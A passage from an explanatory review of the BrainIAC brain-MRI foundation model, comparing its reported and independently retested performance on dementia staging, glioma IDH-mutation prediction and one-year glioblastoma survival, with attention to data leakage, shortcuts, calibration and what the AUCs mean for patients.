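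An earlier version of the BrainDINO paper seems to have made this mistake. It listed 1,636 training "subjects" and 546 validation "subjects" from ADNI. Those add up to 2,182, the number of scans, so the team had evidently split the data by scan. In the current version, Wu and colleagues split the data by person. The AUCs for sorting people into normal, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's groups changed as follows:

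| Frozen encoder | Split by scan | Split by person |
|---|---|---|
| BrainDINO | 0.954 | 0.69 |
| BrainMVP | 0.872 | 0.62 |
| BM-MAE | 0.762 | 0.64 |
| BrainIAC | 0.666 | 0.59 |

The inflation varied between models. BrainDINO's lead over BrainIAC shrank from 0.29 to 0.10, and BrainMVP fell from second place to third. An encoder that records fine individual detail benefits most from leakage, so a leaky test can greatly exaggerate the differences between models. The split may not explain all of the drop, since other parts of the set-up seem to have changed too. For instance, BrainIAC's brain-age error rose from 7.50 years in the earlier version to 19.40 in the current one.

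Leakage of this kind is unlikely to explain BrainIAC's own 0.88, because OASIS-1 has only 20 more scans than people and therefore few repeat scans that could leak.

### ADNI and the stages of dementia

With the data split by person, frozen BrainIAC had an AUC of 0.725 for telling Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition and 0.588 for telling mild impairment from normal cognition. The lower score for mild impairment makes sense, because the brain has usually shrunk less at that stage than in dementia. BrainDINO did better on both tasks, whether frozen or fine-tuned, scoring 0.85 to 0.87 on Alzheimer's disease and 0.70 to 0.74 on mild impairment.

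The 0.588 is the closest thing to an independent check of the authors' claim, since it comes from the same task on a different dataset. It suggests that early impairment is hard to detect from BrainIAC's features unless fine-tuning changes them. ADNI may not have been entirely new to BrainIAC, though. Tak and colleagues list it in the preprint's data pool, along with OASIS-2 and OASIS-3, so the encoder may have processed some of these scans during pretraining, without their diagnoses. If it did, that should have improved its result.

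Simulated scanner faults made little difference to BrainIAC's three-way ADNI score. It fell from 0.59 to 0.55 under a severe change of contrast, while BrainMVP's fell from 0.62 to 0.42. This is consistent with the authors' claim that BrainIAC is stable, although its score was already low before the change.

Gulluk and colleagues set a more detailed task, classifying each person into one of the five levels of the Clinical Dementia Rating. BrainIAC's AUC was 0.626, ahead of MedicalNet (0.599) and BrainSegFounder (0.586) but behind the team's own encoder (0.717). About a third of their 35,309 scans had a rating, and BrainIAC's score varied by about 0.007 across the five rounds of testing, so bad luck with a small sample can't explain this result, though it might explain the one on OASIS-1.

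The same frozen features scored 0.908 at sorting scans into eight diagnostic groups, which included Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and brain tumors. Much of the sorting was easy, so this score may overstate how well BrainIAC recognizes disease. The tumor scans came from two collections and the Parkinson's scans from another, each with its own scanners, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the collection. Gulluk and colleagues found that a scan's collection could be identified almost perfectly from their own encoder's features, and they warn that any medical use would need tests on matched groups. The dementia ratings came from a few studies of aging that each included both healthy and impaired people, so recognizing the collection would help a classifier less.

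### A test on 88 people in Nigeria

In September 2026, *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* tested BrainIAC on scans from three diagnostic centers in Nigeria, whose magnets ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 tesla. A 0.3-tesla magnet gives a much weaker signal than the 1.5- and 3-tesla scanners used for most research collections, so its images are noisier. Of the 88 people scanned, 31 had dementia, 22 had Parkinson's disease and 35 were healthy.

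The researchers trained a linear classifier on BrainIAC's frozen features to sort people into the three groups, and did the same with three other pretrained encoders, Neuro-JEPA, NeuroVFM and Primus. For comparison, they trained a small 3D vision transformer from scratch on the Nigerian scans. Many people had several scans of the same type, so the team used image-quality software to choose one of each. They kept each person in a single fold of the five-fold cross-validation. The totals below vary because some healthy people lacked one or more sequences. The table gives each model's accuracy and the accuracy of answering "dementia" every time.

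| Images | People | Always "dementia" | Frozen BrainIAC | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 79 | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.507 |
| T2 | 80 | 0.388 | 0.375 | 0.462 |
| T1 and T2 | 75 | 0.413 | 0.400 | 0.533 |
| FLAIR | 80 | 0.388 | 0.351 | 0.466 |

BrainIAC never did better than giving everyone the same label. When it had both T1 and T2 images, it labeled almost everyone as having dementia and correctly identified no one with Parkinson's disease. Its AUC on T1 was 0.587, so its features ranked people slightly better than chance, even though its final labels weren't useful.

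The other pretrained encoders did little better. On T1 they scored between 0.382 and 0.393, although Neuro-JEPA was pretrained on about 1.5 million scans and NeuroVFM on more than 5 million. The one partial exception was Neuro-JEPA on FLAIR, with an accuracy of 0.448 and an AUC of 0.684, slightly above the from-scratch network's AUC of 0.675. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that a clinic can freeze any of these encoders, BrainIAC included, and get good results by training a small classifier on a few dozen local patients.

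Even that conclusion is tentative, because the study is small. The team compared the from-scratch network with each of the four encoders on each of the four sets of images, and only three of the 16 comparisons were statistically significant. All three were on T1, and the one with BrainIAC was barely significant (p = 0.044). The paper also reports the winning network's accuracy on T1 and T2 together as 53.3%, but the correct answers it lists for each group add up to 45 of 75, or 60%.

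The groups also differ in average age, which was 34 for the healthy people, 65 for those with dementia and 61 for those with Parkinson's disease. A network could therefore do well by telling young brains from old ones. If ages within each group roughly follow a bell curve, labeling everyone under 50 as healthy and everyone else as having dementia would be right on about 60% of the T1 cases, which is better than any network in the study did on T1.

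This makes BrainIAC's failure harder to interpret. Its frozen features carry considerable information about age, as the test by Gulluk and colleagues showed, and that alone should have separated most of the healthy people from the patients. Either the Nigerian images were so unfamiliar that the information was lost, or the classifier's training didn't extract it. NeuroVFM and Primus also classified nearly everyone the same way, which lends some support to the second explanation. Adapting the encoders might have helped settle the question, but the team didn't try it. Mouheb and colleagues, however, gained little from lightly adapting BrainIAC to Nigerian scans.

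It is also unclear whether the from-scratch network learned to recognize disease. The researchers mapped the image regions that most influenced each network's answers. In nearly every type of scan, the from-scratch network's maps showed a bright spot at one side edge of the image. Skull stripping should leave little there but empty background, so the network may have picked up some trace of how a clinic made or stored its images. The researchers raise the possibility of such a shortcut, but note that maps of this kind can't prove it.

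## Predicting a tumor's IDH mutation

In the IDH task, BrainIAC uses a FLAIR scan and a T1CE scan to predict whether a glioma carries an IDH mutation, which neither scan shows directly.

### What the mutation does

The IDH genes code for enzymes that convert isocitrate into alpha-ketoglutarate. A mutated enzyme converts alpha-ketoglutarate into D-2HG, which builds up in the cell and blocks other enzymes that need alpha-ketoglutarate. This helps drive the tumor's growth, according to *Small-Molecule Drugs in Pediatric Neuro-Oncology*. Even so, patients with mutated gliomas have a notably better outlook than those with unmutated, or wildtype, gliomas.

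Under the World Health Organization's 2021 classification, a glioma counts as an astrocytoma only if it has an IDH mutation, as *Diagnosis of Isocitrate Dehydrogenase-Mutant Astrocytoma in the Subcallosal Gyrus* explains. The same paper cites studies suggesting that patients with these tumors benefit more from aggressive surgery than patients with other tumors that look low-grade on a scan. Surgeons therefore have reason to find out whether a tumor has the mutation before they operate.

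The mutation also determines who can take vorasidenib, a drug that blocks the mutated enzyme. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in August 2024 for grade 2 gliomas after surgery, according to *Isocitrate Dehydrogenase Mutations in Cancer*. Diffuse gliomas in adults range from grade 2 to grade 4, the most aggressive. *Targeting of Mutant Isocitrate Dehydrogenase in Glioma* reports that in a trial of 331 patients, the median time before the tumor progressed was 27.7 months with the drug and 11.1 months with a placebo.

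Laboratories identify the mutation by sequencing the tumor's DNA or staining its cells, and *IDH Mutations in Glioma* notes that both methods need tissue. A biopsy is invasive and costly, and the needle can miss the relevant part of the tumor. But a patient who qualifies for vorasidenib has already had surgery, so tissue is available. A prediction from a scan would be more useful before surgery, to help plan the operation, or for a patient who can't safely have one.

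### What shows on a scan

Mutated tumors tend to have well-defined borders and brighten little or not at all with contrast, according to *Imaging biomarkers for detecting IDH mutations and monitoring response*. Some also show the "T2-FLAIR mismatch sign," in which the tumor is evenly bright on T2 but dark on FLAIR, except for a bright rim. Few unmutated tumors show this sign (high specificity), but many mutated ones lack it (low sensitivity).

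A tumor's location also helps predict its IDH status. *IDH status shapes glioma oncotopy*, which mapped 644 gliomas, found mutated tumors more often near the front of the brain and on the side of the temporal lobe, and unmutated glioblastomas more often in deep structures. The part of the tumor that didn't take up contrast averaged 25.5 milliliters in mutated tumors and 54.2 in unmutated ones.

None of these traits is enough to tell whether a particular patient's tumor has the mutation. In *Preoperative prediction of IDH genotypes and prognosis in adult-type diffuse gliomas*, 38 of 41 unmutated tumors clearly brightened with contrast, but so did 13 of 22 mutated ones. In the mapping study, only 31 of 117 mutated tumors had any part that brightened, so how useful this clue is depends on which patients a hospital sees. Findings on size also conflict. *IDH Mutations in Glioma* lists larger tumors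 as a sign of the mutation, but the mapping study found the opposite.

The patient's age is another clue. People with grade 2 mutated gliomas are often between 20 and 40, according to *Vorasidenib for IDH-mutant grade 2 gliomas*. A network could therefore improve its score by recognizing a young brain while using little information from the tumor.

### The UCSF data

The preprint's scans came from UCSF-PDGM, a public collection from the University of California San Francisco that several retests also used. Calabrese, Villanueva-Meyer and colleagues (2021) describe it in *The University of California San Francisco Preoperative Diffuse Glioma MRI (UCSF-PDGM) Dataset*. The collection covers 500 adults scanned there before surgery between 2015 and 2021, all on the same model of 3-tesla scanner. The IDH labels came from genetic sequencing of tumor tissue.

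The preprint appears to reverse the counts of mutated and unmutated tumors. Tak and colleagues report 392 mutated and 103 unmutated. *Hierarchical Brain Structure Modeling for Predicting Genotype of Glioma* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 103 mutated and 392 unmutated for the same collection. Calabrese and colleagues count 106 mutated tumors among their 500, which supports the second version. The error probably didn't affect the preprint's AUC. Even if the team had also swapped the labels in its code, the network would have learned to rank the tumors in the opposite order, and the AUC would have been the same.

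The description of the task is also misleading. Tak and colleagues call it IDH prediction in a "low-grade glioma setting", and The Brighter Side of News uses similar words for the published version. But about 80% of the tumors in UCSF-PDGM are grade 4, as the counts by Calabrese and colleagues show:

| Grade | Patients | With an IDH mutation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 46 | 84% |
| 3 | 43 | 29 | 67% |
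| 4 | 400 | 30 | 8% |

This matters because grade and mutation are closely linked here. Based on the counts in the table, a program that used only grade, ranking grade 2 tumors as most likely to be mutated, then grade 3, then grade 4, would have an AUC of about 0.83. BrainIAC doesn't receive the grade, but the most aggressive gliomas usually brighten with contrast, which a T1CE scan shows. A network can therefore do well on this collection by recognizing aggressive tumors, without detecting anything specific to the mutation.

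Predicting "unmutated" for every patient would be right for 79% of these patients. Tang and colleagues compared 13 methods on the collection, and only two clearly beat that figure. The better one, their own, classified 84 of 99 test patients correctly.

### The authors' results

The table gives the AUCs for both versions of BrainIAC and for the preprint's comparison models.

| Training data | BrainIAC, published | BrainIAC, preprint | MedicalNet, preprint | From scratch, preprint |
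|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example per class | 0.64 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The preprint's scores are very uncertain because its 99 test scans included only about 21 mutated tumors. The 95% interval around 0.76 runs from 0.61 to 0.90, or from mediocre to excellent. With 10% of the data (40 patients), the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.72, which includes 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. The published version's 0.79 may therefore not be a real improvement on 0.76.

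BrainIAC's lead over the network trained from scratch is better supported. Their intervals overlap, but both networks classified the same patients, and the difference was significant in a test that accounts for this (p = 0.014). As noted earlier, though, the network trained from scratch may have been a weak baseline.

The score of 0.64 from one example per class is surprising, since the network had labels for only two patients. Training on a tenth of the data raised the score by only 0.04. Perhaps two examples are enough to learn an obvious difference, such as how much contrast a tumor takes up, while subtler signs require far more examples. The 0.04 gain could also be due to chance if the published test set was about the size of the preprint's.

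Tak and colleagues also scored how far the image regions that influenced the preprint's network lay from the tumor, with lower scores meaning closer. BrainIAC scored about 28.7 on both sequences and the from-scratch network about 31.3, so BrainIAC relied on regions somewhat nearer the tumor, but its score was only 8% lower. The IDH task was also the most sensitive to artificial changes in contrast, which makes sense because several visible signs of the mutation are differences in brightness.

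All the preprint's training and test patients came from one hospital, so its result doesn't show how well the network would work at others. UCSF-PDGM was also in the preprint's data pool, so the encoder may have processed some of the test scans, without their labels, during pretraining.

Other methods have higher reported scores. *Diagnostic performance of deep learning for predicting glioma isocitrate dehydrogenase*, a meta-analysis, gives a combined AUC of 0.88 for deep-learning models on test patients. These models were trained on different patients, so the comparison is rough, but an AUC of 0.79 is not high for this task.

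### The Bern benchmark

In June 2026, Hollet and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Bern and its hospital, published the most thorough independent test of BrainIAC on this task. They had no brain MRI model of their own in the comparison. They used four collections of patients scanned before treatment and one of patients scanned after it had begun:

| Collection | Patients | Grade 4 | With an IDH mutation |
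|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF-PDGM | 494 | 395 | 21% |
| UPENN-GBM | 515 | 515 | 3.1% |
| EGD | 467 | 259 | 33% |
| UTSW-Glioma | 619 | 416 | 28% |
| UCSD-PTGBM (after treatment) | 123 | 123 | 9.8% |

For each of the first four, the team randomly divided the patients into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) groups, with a similar mix of mutations, grades and ages in each. They did this five times and averaged the results. Each method used FLAIR and T1CE scans from the same patients.

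Four of the methods were frozen image encoders with a linear probe: BrainIAC, BrainDINO, MRI-Core and BiomedCLIP. BiomedCLIP is a general biomedical model, trained to match 15 million images of many kinds with their accompanying text.

The other two methods used radiomics, which turns an outlined tumor into measurements that people designed in advance. Software took 107 measurements from each scan: 14 of the tumor's shape, 18 of its brightness values and 75 of its texture, such as how often bright and dark voxels sit side by side. Each patient had two scans, which gave 214 measurements. The team dropped those that never varied, and one from each pair that carried nearly the same information.

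They fed the remaining measurements to logistic regression, a standard method that weights and adds them up, and to TabPFN, a foundation model for tables. TabPFN learned from artificial tables, each with its own relationship between the columns and the label to be predicted. A researcher gives it a table of labeled patients plus a row for a new patient, and it estimates the new patient's label. Its weights don't change, so it needs no training on the hospital's data.

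The average AUCs over the four pre-treatment collections were as follows:

| Method | What it received | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Measurements of the outlined tumor | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression | Measurements of the outlined tumor | 0.88 |
| BiomedCLIP | Three slices through the tumor | 0.85 |
| BrainDINO | Three slices through the tumor | 0.82 |
| MRI-Core | Three slices through the tumor | Last or near last |
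| BrainIAC | The whole brain | Last or near last |

Both radiomics methods beat BrainIAC on all these collections. Earlier radiomics studies also scored high, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.96 for predicting the mutation, according to *MRI-Based Radiomics for Non-Invasive Prediction of Molecular Biomarkers in Gliomas*.

UPENN-GBM deserves less weight than the other three. Only 16 of its patients had the mutation, so a test group of about 77 people contained two or three of them, and a single unusual tumor could change the AUC a great deal. That's unfortunate, because every tumor in it was grade 4, so it's the only collection where recognizing the grade couldn't help predict the mutation.

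The team then trained each method on one collection and tested it on all the patients in another. The AUCs of the best methods mostly fell by 0.05 to 0.15, and TabPFN still performed best on average.

Every method's AUC dropped by 0.10 to 0.30 on the post-treatment patients. Most of them had already had surgery, so their scans showed cavities and scars where a tumor had been. The radiomics methods lost the most, plausibly because measurements of a tumor's shape and texture mean something else after a surgeon has removed much of it. BiomedCLIP and BrainDINO scored highest, each reaching an AUC of about 0.74, but only 12 of the 123 patients had the mutation, too few to rank the methods with confidence.

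### How far to trust the probabilities

Hollet and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having the mutation, about 30 of them have it. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it doubles everyone's true chance.

Their measure, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the predicted and actual rates across ten groups of patients, sorted by predicted probability. A perfect score is 0.

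| Test | BrainIAC | BiomedCLIP | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF-PDGM | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| UPENN-GBM | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| EGD | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| UTSW-Glioma | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Trained on one collection, tested on another | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| After treatment | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

On UCSF-PDGM, BrainIAC's probabilities were off by 28 percentage points on average. A doctor couldn't use them as they stand.

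Much of this error may come from how the team trained the classifiers and not from BrainIAC's features. Mutated tumors are a minority, so the team gave them more weight in training. On UCSF-PDGM, each one counted about 3.8 times as much as an unmutated one. With that weighting, a classifier that had learned nothing would give every patient a 50% chance of having the mutation. Since 21% had it, the classifier would be off by 29 points, almost exactly BrainIAC's error. The same calculation gives 17 points for EGD and 22 for UTSW-Glioma, where BrainIAC's errors were 15 and 22. TabPFN ran on its default settings, apparently without such weighting.

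A hospital could undo the weighting by dividing the predicted odds by 3.8, which turns a prediction of 50% into 21%. This would improve BrainIAC's calibration but not its ranking of patients. BiomedCLIP's classifier used the same weighting but had much smaller errors, presumably because its features separated the tumors better.

### Which models were told where the tumor was

BrainIAC was at a disadvantage in the Bern benchmark because every other method benefited from an outline of the tumor. The radiomics software measured only the region inside it. For the other three encoders, the team used the outline to choose slices a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up the tumor. BrainIAC received the whole brain, and its encoder stayed frozen, so it couldn't learn to focus on the tumor.

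Details of a tumor are easily lost when the encoder summarizes a whole brain. If the scan has to fit into a cube 96 voxels wide, each of the encoder's 216 blocks covers a cube of tissue about 32 millimeters wide, or 33 milliliters. The non-enhancing part of a mutated tumor is smaller than that on average, at 25.5 milliliters according to the mapping study. The clues to the mutation may therefore be in only a handful of blocks, while the encoder's single summary also has to describe the other 200 or so.

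For UCSF-PDGM, software drafted the tumor outlines, annotators corrected them by hand, and a neuroradiologist with more than 15 years' experience approved each one. A hospital could expect TabPFN's 0.92 if it had outlines of similar quality, but not from the scans alone. BrainIAC has the practical advantage of making predictions without an outline. Nobody in these studies tried the obvious compromise of cropping the scan around the tumor before giving it to BrainIAC.

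Still, the missing outline can't fully explain BrainIAC's poor result. MRI-Core had the same tumor slices as BiomedCLIP and ranked near the bottom with BrainIAC. In two other retests, frozen encoders that received the whole brain did much better than BrainIAC.

### Two more retests

Wu and colleagues tested frozen encoders on 92 UCSF-PDGM patients, with up to 360 others for training. None of the encoders received an outline of the tumor.

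| Frozen encoder | AUC with 10% of the labels | AUC with all the labels |
|---|---|---|
| BrainDINO | 0.858 | 0.901 |
| BrainMVP | 0.682 | 0.819 |
| BM-MAE | 0.603 | 0.633 |
| BrainIAC | 0.580 | 0.583 |
| DINOv3 | 0.512 | 0.478 |

BrainIAC barely improved with ten times as many labels, which suggests that its classifier had little useful information. The test had only 19 patients in the mutated group, so the 95% interval around 0.583 is wide, from roughly 0.43 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues also put tumors of unknown status in the mutated group. This would have lowered the highest score any model could reach, but it doesn't easily explain why BrainIAC scored so far below BrainDINO on the same patients.

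BrainIAC did much better in the test by Gulluk and colleagues, with an AUC of 0.805 from T1CE scans alone. BrainSegFounder scored 0.780 and MedicalNet 0.636. The team's own encoder scored 0.937, but its pretraining had included these scans.

This test offered an extra shortcut, however. Gulluk and colleagues combined UCSF-PDGM, where about 21% of patients have the mutation, with UPENN-GBM, where about 3% do. A program that could tell which hospital a scan came from, and nothing else, could rank every San Francisco patient above every Pennsylvania patient. About 87% of the mutated tumors came from San Francisco, compared with 44% of the unmutated ones, so its AUC would be

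0.5 + ½ × (0.87 − 0.44) ≈ 0.71

If BrainIAC's features reveal a scan's source, as those of the team's own encoder do, part of its 0.805 score reflects the source rather than the tumor. Wu and colleagues used a single collection, which rules out this shortcut, but their test is much smaller.

### From an AUC to a patient

An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a doctor needs a yes or no for one person. To give that answer, the hospital has to choose a cutoff for the model's score. The cutoff determines the model's sensitivity, which is the share of mutated tumors it correctly identifies, and its specificity, which is the share of unmutated tumors it correctly identifies.

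Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity classifies 100 patients like those in UCSF-PDGM, 21 of whom have the mutation. These rates are slightly better than is typical for a model with BrainIAC's published AUC of 0.79.

| | Mutated | Unmutated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "mutated" | 17 | 24 | 41 |
| Model answers "unmutated" | 4 | 55 | 59 |
| Total | 21 | 79 | 100 |

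Only 17 of the 41 positive answers are right. The model catches most of the mutated tumors, but there are so many unmutated ones that false positives outnumber true positives. Of the 59 negative answers, 55 are right, and the other four miss a mutation. But 79% of the patients had no mutation, so a negative answer raises a doctor's confidence that the tumor is unmutated only from 79% to 93%.

A better model would help only somewhat. In the meta-analysis, deep-learning models had an average sensitivity of 80.4% and specificity of 84.6%. At those rates, about 58% of positive results would be correct. The estimated specificity in a new setting could be anywhere from 55% to 96%, so a hospital would have to measure these rates on its own patients before relying on them.

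The reliability of a prediction also depends on the mix of patients. If the 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity held in every grade, fewer than one in five positive predictions would be right among grade 4 tumors, where 8% are mutated. Among grades 2 and 3, where 77% are mutated, about nine in ten positive predictions would be right, but about half of the negative ones would be wrong. The prediction matters most for these patients, since vorasidenib is approved only for grade 2 tumors.

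At these error rates, BrainIAC can't replace a biopsy. A patient with a false negative could miss a drug that delays the tumor's growth, and a false positive could lead a surgeon to remove more of the brain than the tumor justifies. Tissue also provides information that an IDH prediction doesn't, such as whether the tumor has lost parts of chromosomes 1 and 19, which distinguishes an oligodendroglioma from an astrocytoma. If a patient can't have a biopsy, doctors could still consider the prediction alongside the patient's age and the signs a radiologist can see.

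## Predicting survival with glioblastoma

For its survival task, BrainIAC uses brain scans to predict whether a patient with glioblastoma will be alive one year after treatment. Glioblastoma is the most common and most aggressive cancer that starts in the adult brain. Half of patients die within about 12 to 14 months, and 5.5% live for five years, as Abler, Pusterla and colleagues (2025) report in *The added value of MRI radiomics and deep learning for glioblastoma prognostication*.

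The one-year cutoff is coarse. A patient who dies after 30 days gets the same label as one who dies after 360, while one who dies after 370 counts as a survivor.

### The patients and the risk score

The scans came from UPENN-GBM, a public collection from the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals. In the preprint, Tak and colleagues used scans from 668 patients, 360 of whom lived for more than a year. A program that always predicted survival beyond a year would therefore be right 54% of the time.

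Tak and colleagues started with 671 patients, but Abler and colleagues count 611 in the same collection. Astaraki, Lazzeroni and Toma-Dasu (2026) also count 611 in *A comprehensive evaluation of MRI-based radiogenomics and prognosis prediction in glioma*, and found survival times for only 452 of them. A later release of the records could have filled in missing survival times, but that wouldn't explain the 60 extra patients. The preprint may have counted later scans of some patients as new patients. If so, repeat scans may have inflated the score, as they did in the ADNI data.

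The version of BrainIAC in the preprint averaged the features of a patient's four MRI sequences and converted the result into a single risk score. It used no other information, such as the patient's age, general health or planned treatment.

### Patients whose outcome is unknown

If a hospital loses contact with a patient seven months after treatment, it can't tell whether the patient was alive at one year. Statisticians call such a patient censored. Tak and colleagues left five patients out of one AUC calculation, apparently because they were censored.

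Leaving censored patients out wastes information, since this one is known to have lived at least seven months. A Kaplan-Meier curve, which estimates the share of patients still alive at each point in time, makes use of it. The curve drops only when someone dies:

share alive at time t = product of (1 − deaths ÷ patients still being followed), over every time of death up to t

In a hypothetical group of ten patients, one dies in month 3, one moves away in month 5, and one of the remaining eight dies in month 8. The estimated survival rate after month 8 is 9/10 × 7/8, or 79%. Counting the patient who moved away as dead would give 70%, and counting them as alive would give 80%.

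Researchers commonly use the log-rank test to compare two groups' survival curves. If 60 high-risk and 40 low-risk patients remain when someone dies, the high-risk group's expected share of that death is 0.6, assuming both groups face equal danger. The test adds up these shares over all the deaths and compares the total with the group's actual number of deaths. A p-value below 0.05 means that chance alone would produce a mismatch this large less than one time in 20.

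### A significant gap and a weak prediction

Tak and colleagues called patients high-risk if their score was above the training patients' median, and low-risk otherwise. A significant difference in survival between two such groups can sound more impressive than it is. Here is an invented result for 134 patients, the size of the preprint's test set:

| | Alive at one year | Dead at one year | Total |
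|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group | 44 | 23 | 67 |
| High-risk group | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Total | 72 | 62 | 134 |

In the low-risk group, 66% of patients are alive at one year, compared with 42% in the high-risk group. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.6% of the time. But predicting that everyone in the low-risk group will live a year and everyone in the high-risk group won't would be correct for 83 of the 134 patients (62%), compared with 72 (54%) for predicting that everyone will live. The AUC of this grouping is 0.62.

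Testing ten times as many patients in the same proportions would make the p-value tiny, but the doctor would still be wrong about 38% of them.

### The authors' results

The Brighter Side of News reports that the published version of BrainIAC had an AUC of 0.62 with 10% of the training data and 0.72 with all of it. The preprint also includes results from an external test on 134 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American project that collected tumor samples and data from many hospitals.

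| Model | UPENN-GBM, 10% of training data | UPENN-GBM, all | TCGA, 10% | TCGA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainIAC, published | 0.62 | 0.72 | Not given | Not given |
| BrainIAC, preprint | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| MedicalNet, preprint | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| From scratch, preprint | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

BrainIAC's pretraining helped when labels were scarce. With 10% of the data, or about 53 patients, the preprint's version significantly outperformed both comparison models on the UPENN-GBM test. With all the data, MedicalNet performed nearly as well as BrainIAC.

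The scores on TCGA, the external test, were only slightly lower than on UPENN-GBM. This is encouraging, and it suggests that any double-counted patients didn't inflate the UPENN-GBM score by much. However, the preprint's data pool included both UPENN-GBM and BraTS 2023, which supplied the TCGA scans, so the model may have been pretrained on some of the test scans.

With ten times as many labels, the preprint's BrainIAC barely improved, while the published version gained 0.10. Chance could explain much of this difference. If the published test set was about as large as the preprint's, the 95% interval around 0.72 runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.81, which includes the preprint's 0.68.

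With 20% of the training data (107 patients), the preprint's BrainIAC no longer led in either test. Tak and colleagues call the results with little data "erratic". An unlucky selection of training patients might be the cause, but a hospital that collects 107 cases has only one selection to train on. That number is also well within the range Kann suggested for adapting the model.

The results for risk groups were similar. On the UPENN-GBM test, the preprint's BrainIAC separated high-risk from low-risk patients significantly at every training-set size. MedicalNet did so only with at least 80% of the data, and the network trained from scratch never did. On the TCGA patients, BrainIAC succeeded only with 60% and 100% of the data. The Brighter Side of News reports significant separation "in several settings" for the published version but doesn't list them.

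On TCGA, the version trained on 10% of the data had a slightly higher AUC than the fully trained one, yet only the fully trained one separated the groups. This can happen because the AUC depends on how the model ranks all the patients by their chance of living one year, while the log-rank test ignores the ranking within each group but counts deaths throughout the follow-up. The log-rank test also depends on the cutoff between the groups, and a median from Pennsylvania's patients may divide other hospitals' patients unevenly.

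### A retest with a frozen encoder

Wu and colleagues tested frozen encoders on the same one-year question, using up to 482 UPENN-GBM patients for training and 121 for testing.

| Frozen encoder | AUC with 48 training patients | AUC with 482 |
|---|---|---|
| BrainDINO | 0.589 | 0.683 |
| DINOv3 | 0.548 | 0.614 |
| BrainMVP | 0.542 | 0.590 |
| BrainIAC | 0.591 | 0.576 |
| BM-MAE | 0.599 | 0.546 |

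BrainIAC did as well as BrainDINO with 48 patients. With 482, BrainDINO led by 0.107, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. For a test of this size, the 95% interval around BrainIAC's 0.576 is roughly 0.47 to 0.68, which is consistent with either chance or modest predictive ability. The result doesn't contradict the 0.72 that BrainIAC's developers reported after fine-tuning.

To sort patients into risk groups, Wu and colleagues trained a separate output network to give higher scores to patients who died sooner. Survival did not differ significantly between BrainIAC's risk groups at any amount of training data, but it did between BrainDINO's at every amount. With 20% of the data, median survival was 439 days in BrainDINO's low-risk group and 235 days in its high-risk group.

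This part of the retest deserves some caution, because Wu and colleagues list 289 of the 520 patients as censored. That's surprisingly many for a disease that kills most people within two years, and it leaves only 50 recorded deaths in the test set.

Other methods that use only MRI reach scores close to the published BrainIAC's. Astaraki and colleagues predicted whether patients would live longer than the median for their collection, using radiomics measurements of each tumor and the share of each of 32 brain structures that it occupied. Their best AUC was 0.748 within a collection and 0.719 when they trained on one collection and tested on another. Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues pretrained a model called Alcmaeon on more than 425,000 brain images and maps derived from them (*A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, 2026). Its frozen features gave AUCs of about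 0.72 to 0.74 for survival at one, two and three years in 1,551 glioma patients. The studies differ in their patients and cutoffs, so their scores can't be used to rank the models, but none of the models comes close to reliably forecasting one person's survival.

### What doctors can predict without the network

Doctors already use several facts to estimate how long a patient with glioblastoma will live. *Glioblastoma treatment patterns and outcomes over 18 years* covers 494 patients at an Irish cancer center:

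| Factor | Group | Patients | Median survival in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 65 or younger | 278 | 13.4 |
| | Over 65 | 216 | 7.3 |
| General health (ECOG scale) | 0–1, active or nearly so | 351 | 13.6 |
| | 2, unable to work | 122 | 4.5 |
| | 3–4, mostly or always in bed or a chair | 21 | 2.5 |
| MGMT gene | Methylated | 125 | 13.4 |
| | Not methylated | 167 | 10.4 |
| Surgery | All visible tumor removed | 49 | 16.7 |
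| | Part removed | 291 | 12.4 |
| | Biopsy only | 153 | 5.8 |

The MGMT gene codes for a protein that repairs the DNA damage caused by temozolomide, the standard chemotherapy drug. Methylation, a chemical change to the DNA, can switch the gene off, which makes the drug work better.

These factors overlap. Surgeons can often remove more from a younger, healthier patient, or from a tumor that is easy to reach. Drewes, Koutah and colleagues (*Extent of resection and survival in IDH-wildtype glioblastoma*, 2026) limited their study to 261 patients whose tumors had no IDH mutation, because the mutation itself is associated with longer survival. Median survival was 15.6 months when surgeons removed all of the tumor that brightened with contrast, and 4.8 months when they did not. But none of the 101 patients in the first group had a tumor deep in the brain, compared with 42 of the other 160.

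Researchers separate such effects by estimating a hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of two groups after adjusting for other factors. Drewes and colleagues found a ratio of 1.63 for patients who had more than half but not all of the tumor removed, meaning that their death rate at any given time was 63% higher than that of patients who had all of it removed. In the Irish data, by contrast, the extent of surgery no longer made a significant difference after adjustment, while age, general health and MGMT status still did. *Report of treatment intensity and survival outcomes in older patients with glioblastoma* found that being 70 or older made no difference among patients aged 65 and over after adjustment for health, MGMT status, surgery and later treatment.

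A scan shows some of these factors indirectly. Tumor depth affects how much a surgeon can remove, and brain shrinkage is a clue to the patient's age. BrainIAC could therefore predict survival well above chance by picking up information already in the patient's record.

### Whether the scan adds anything

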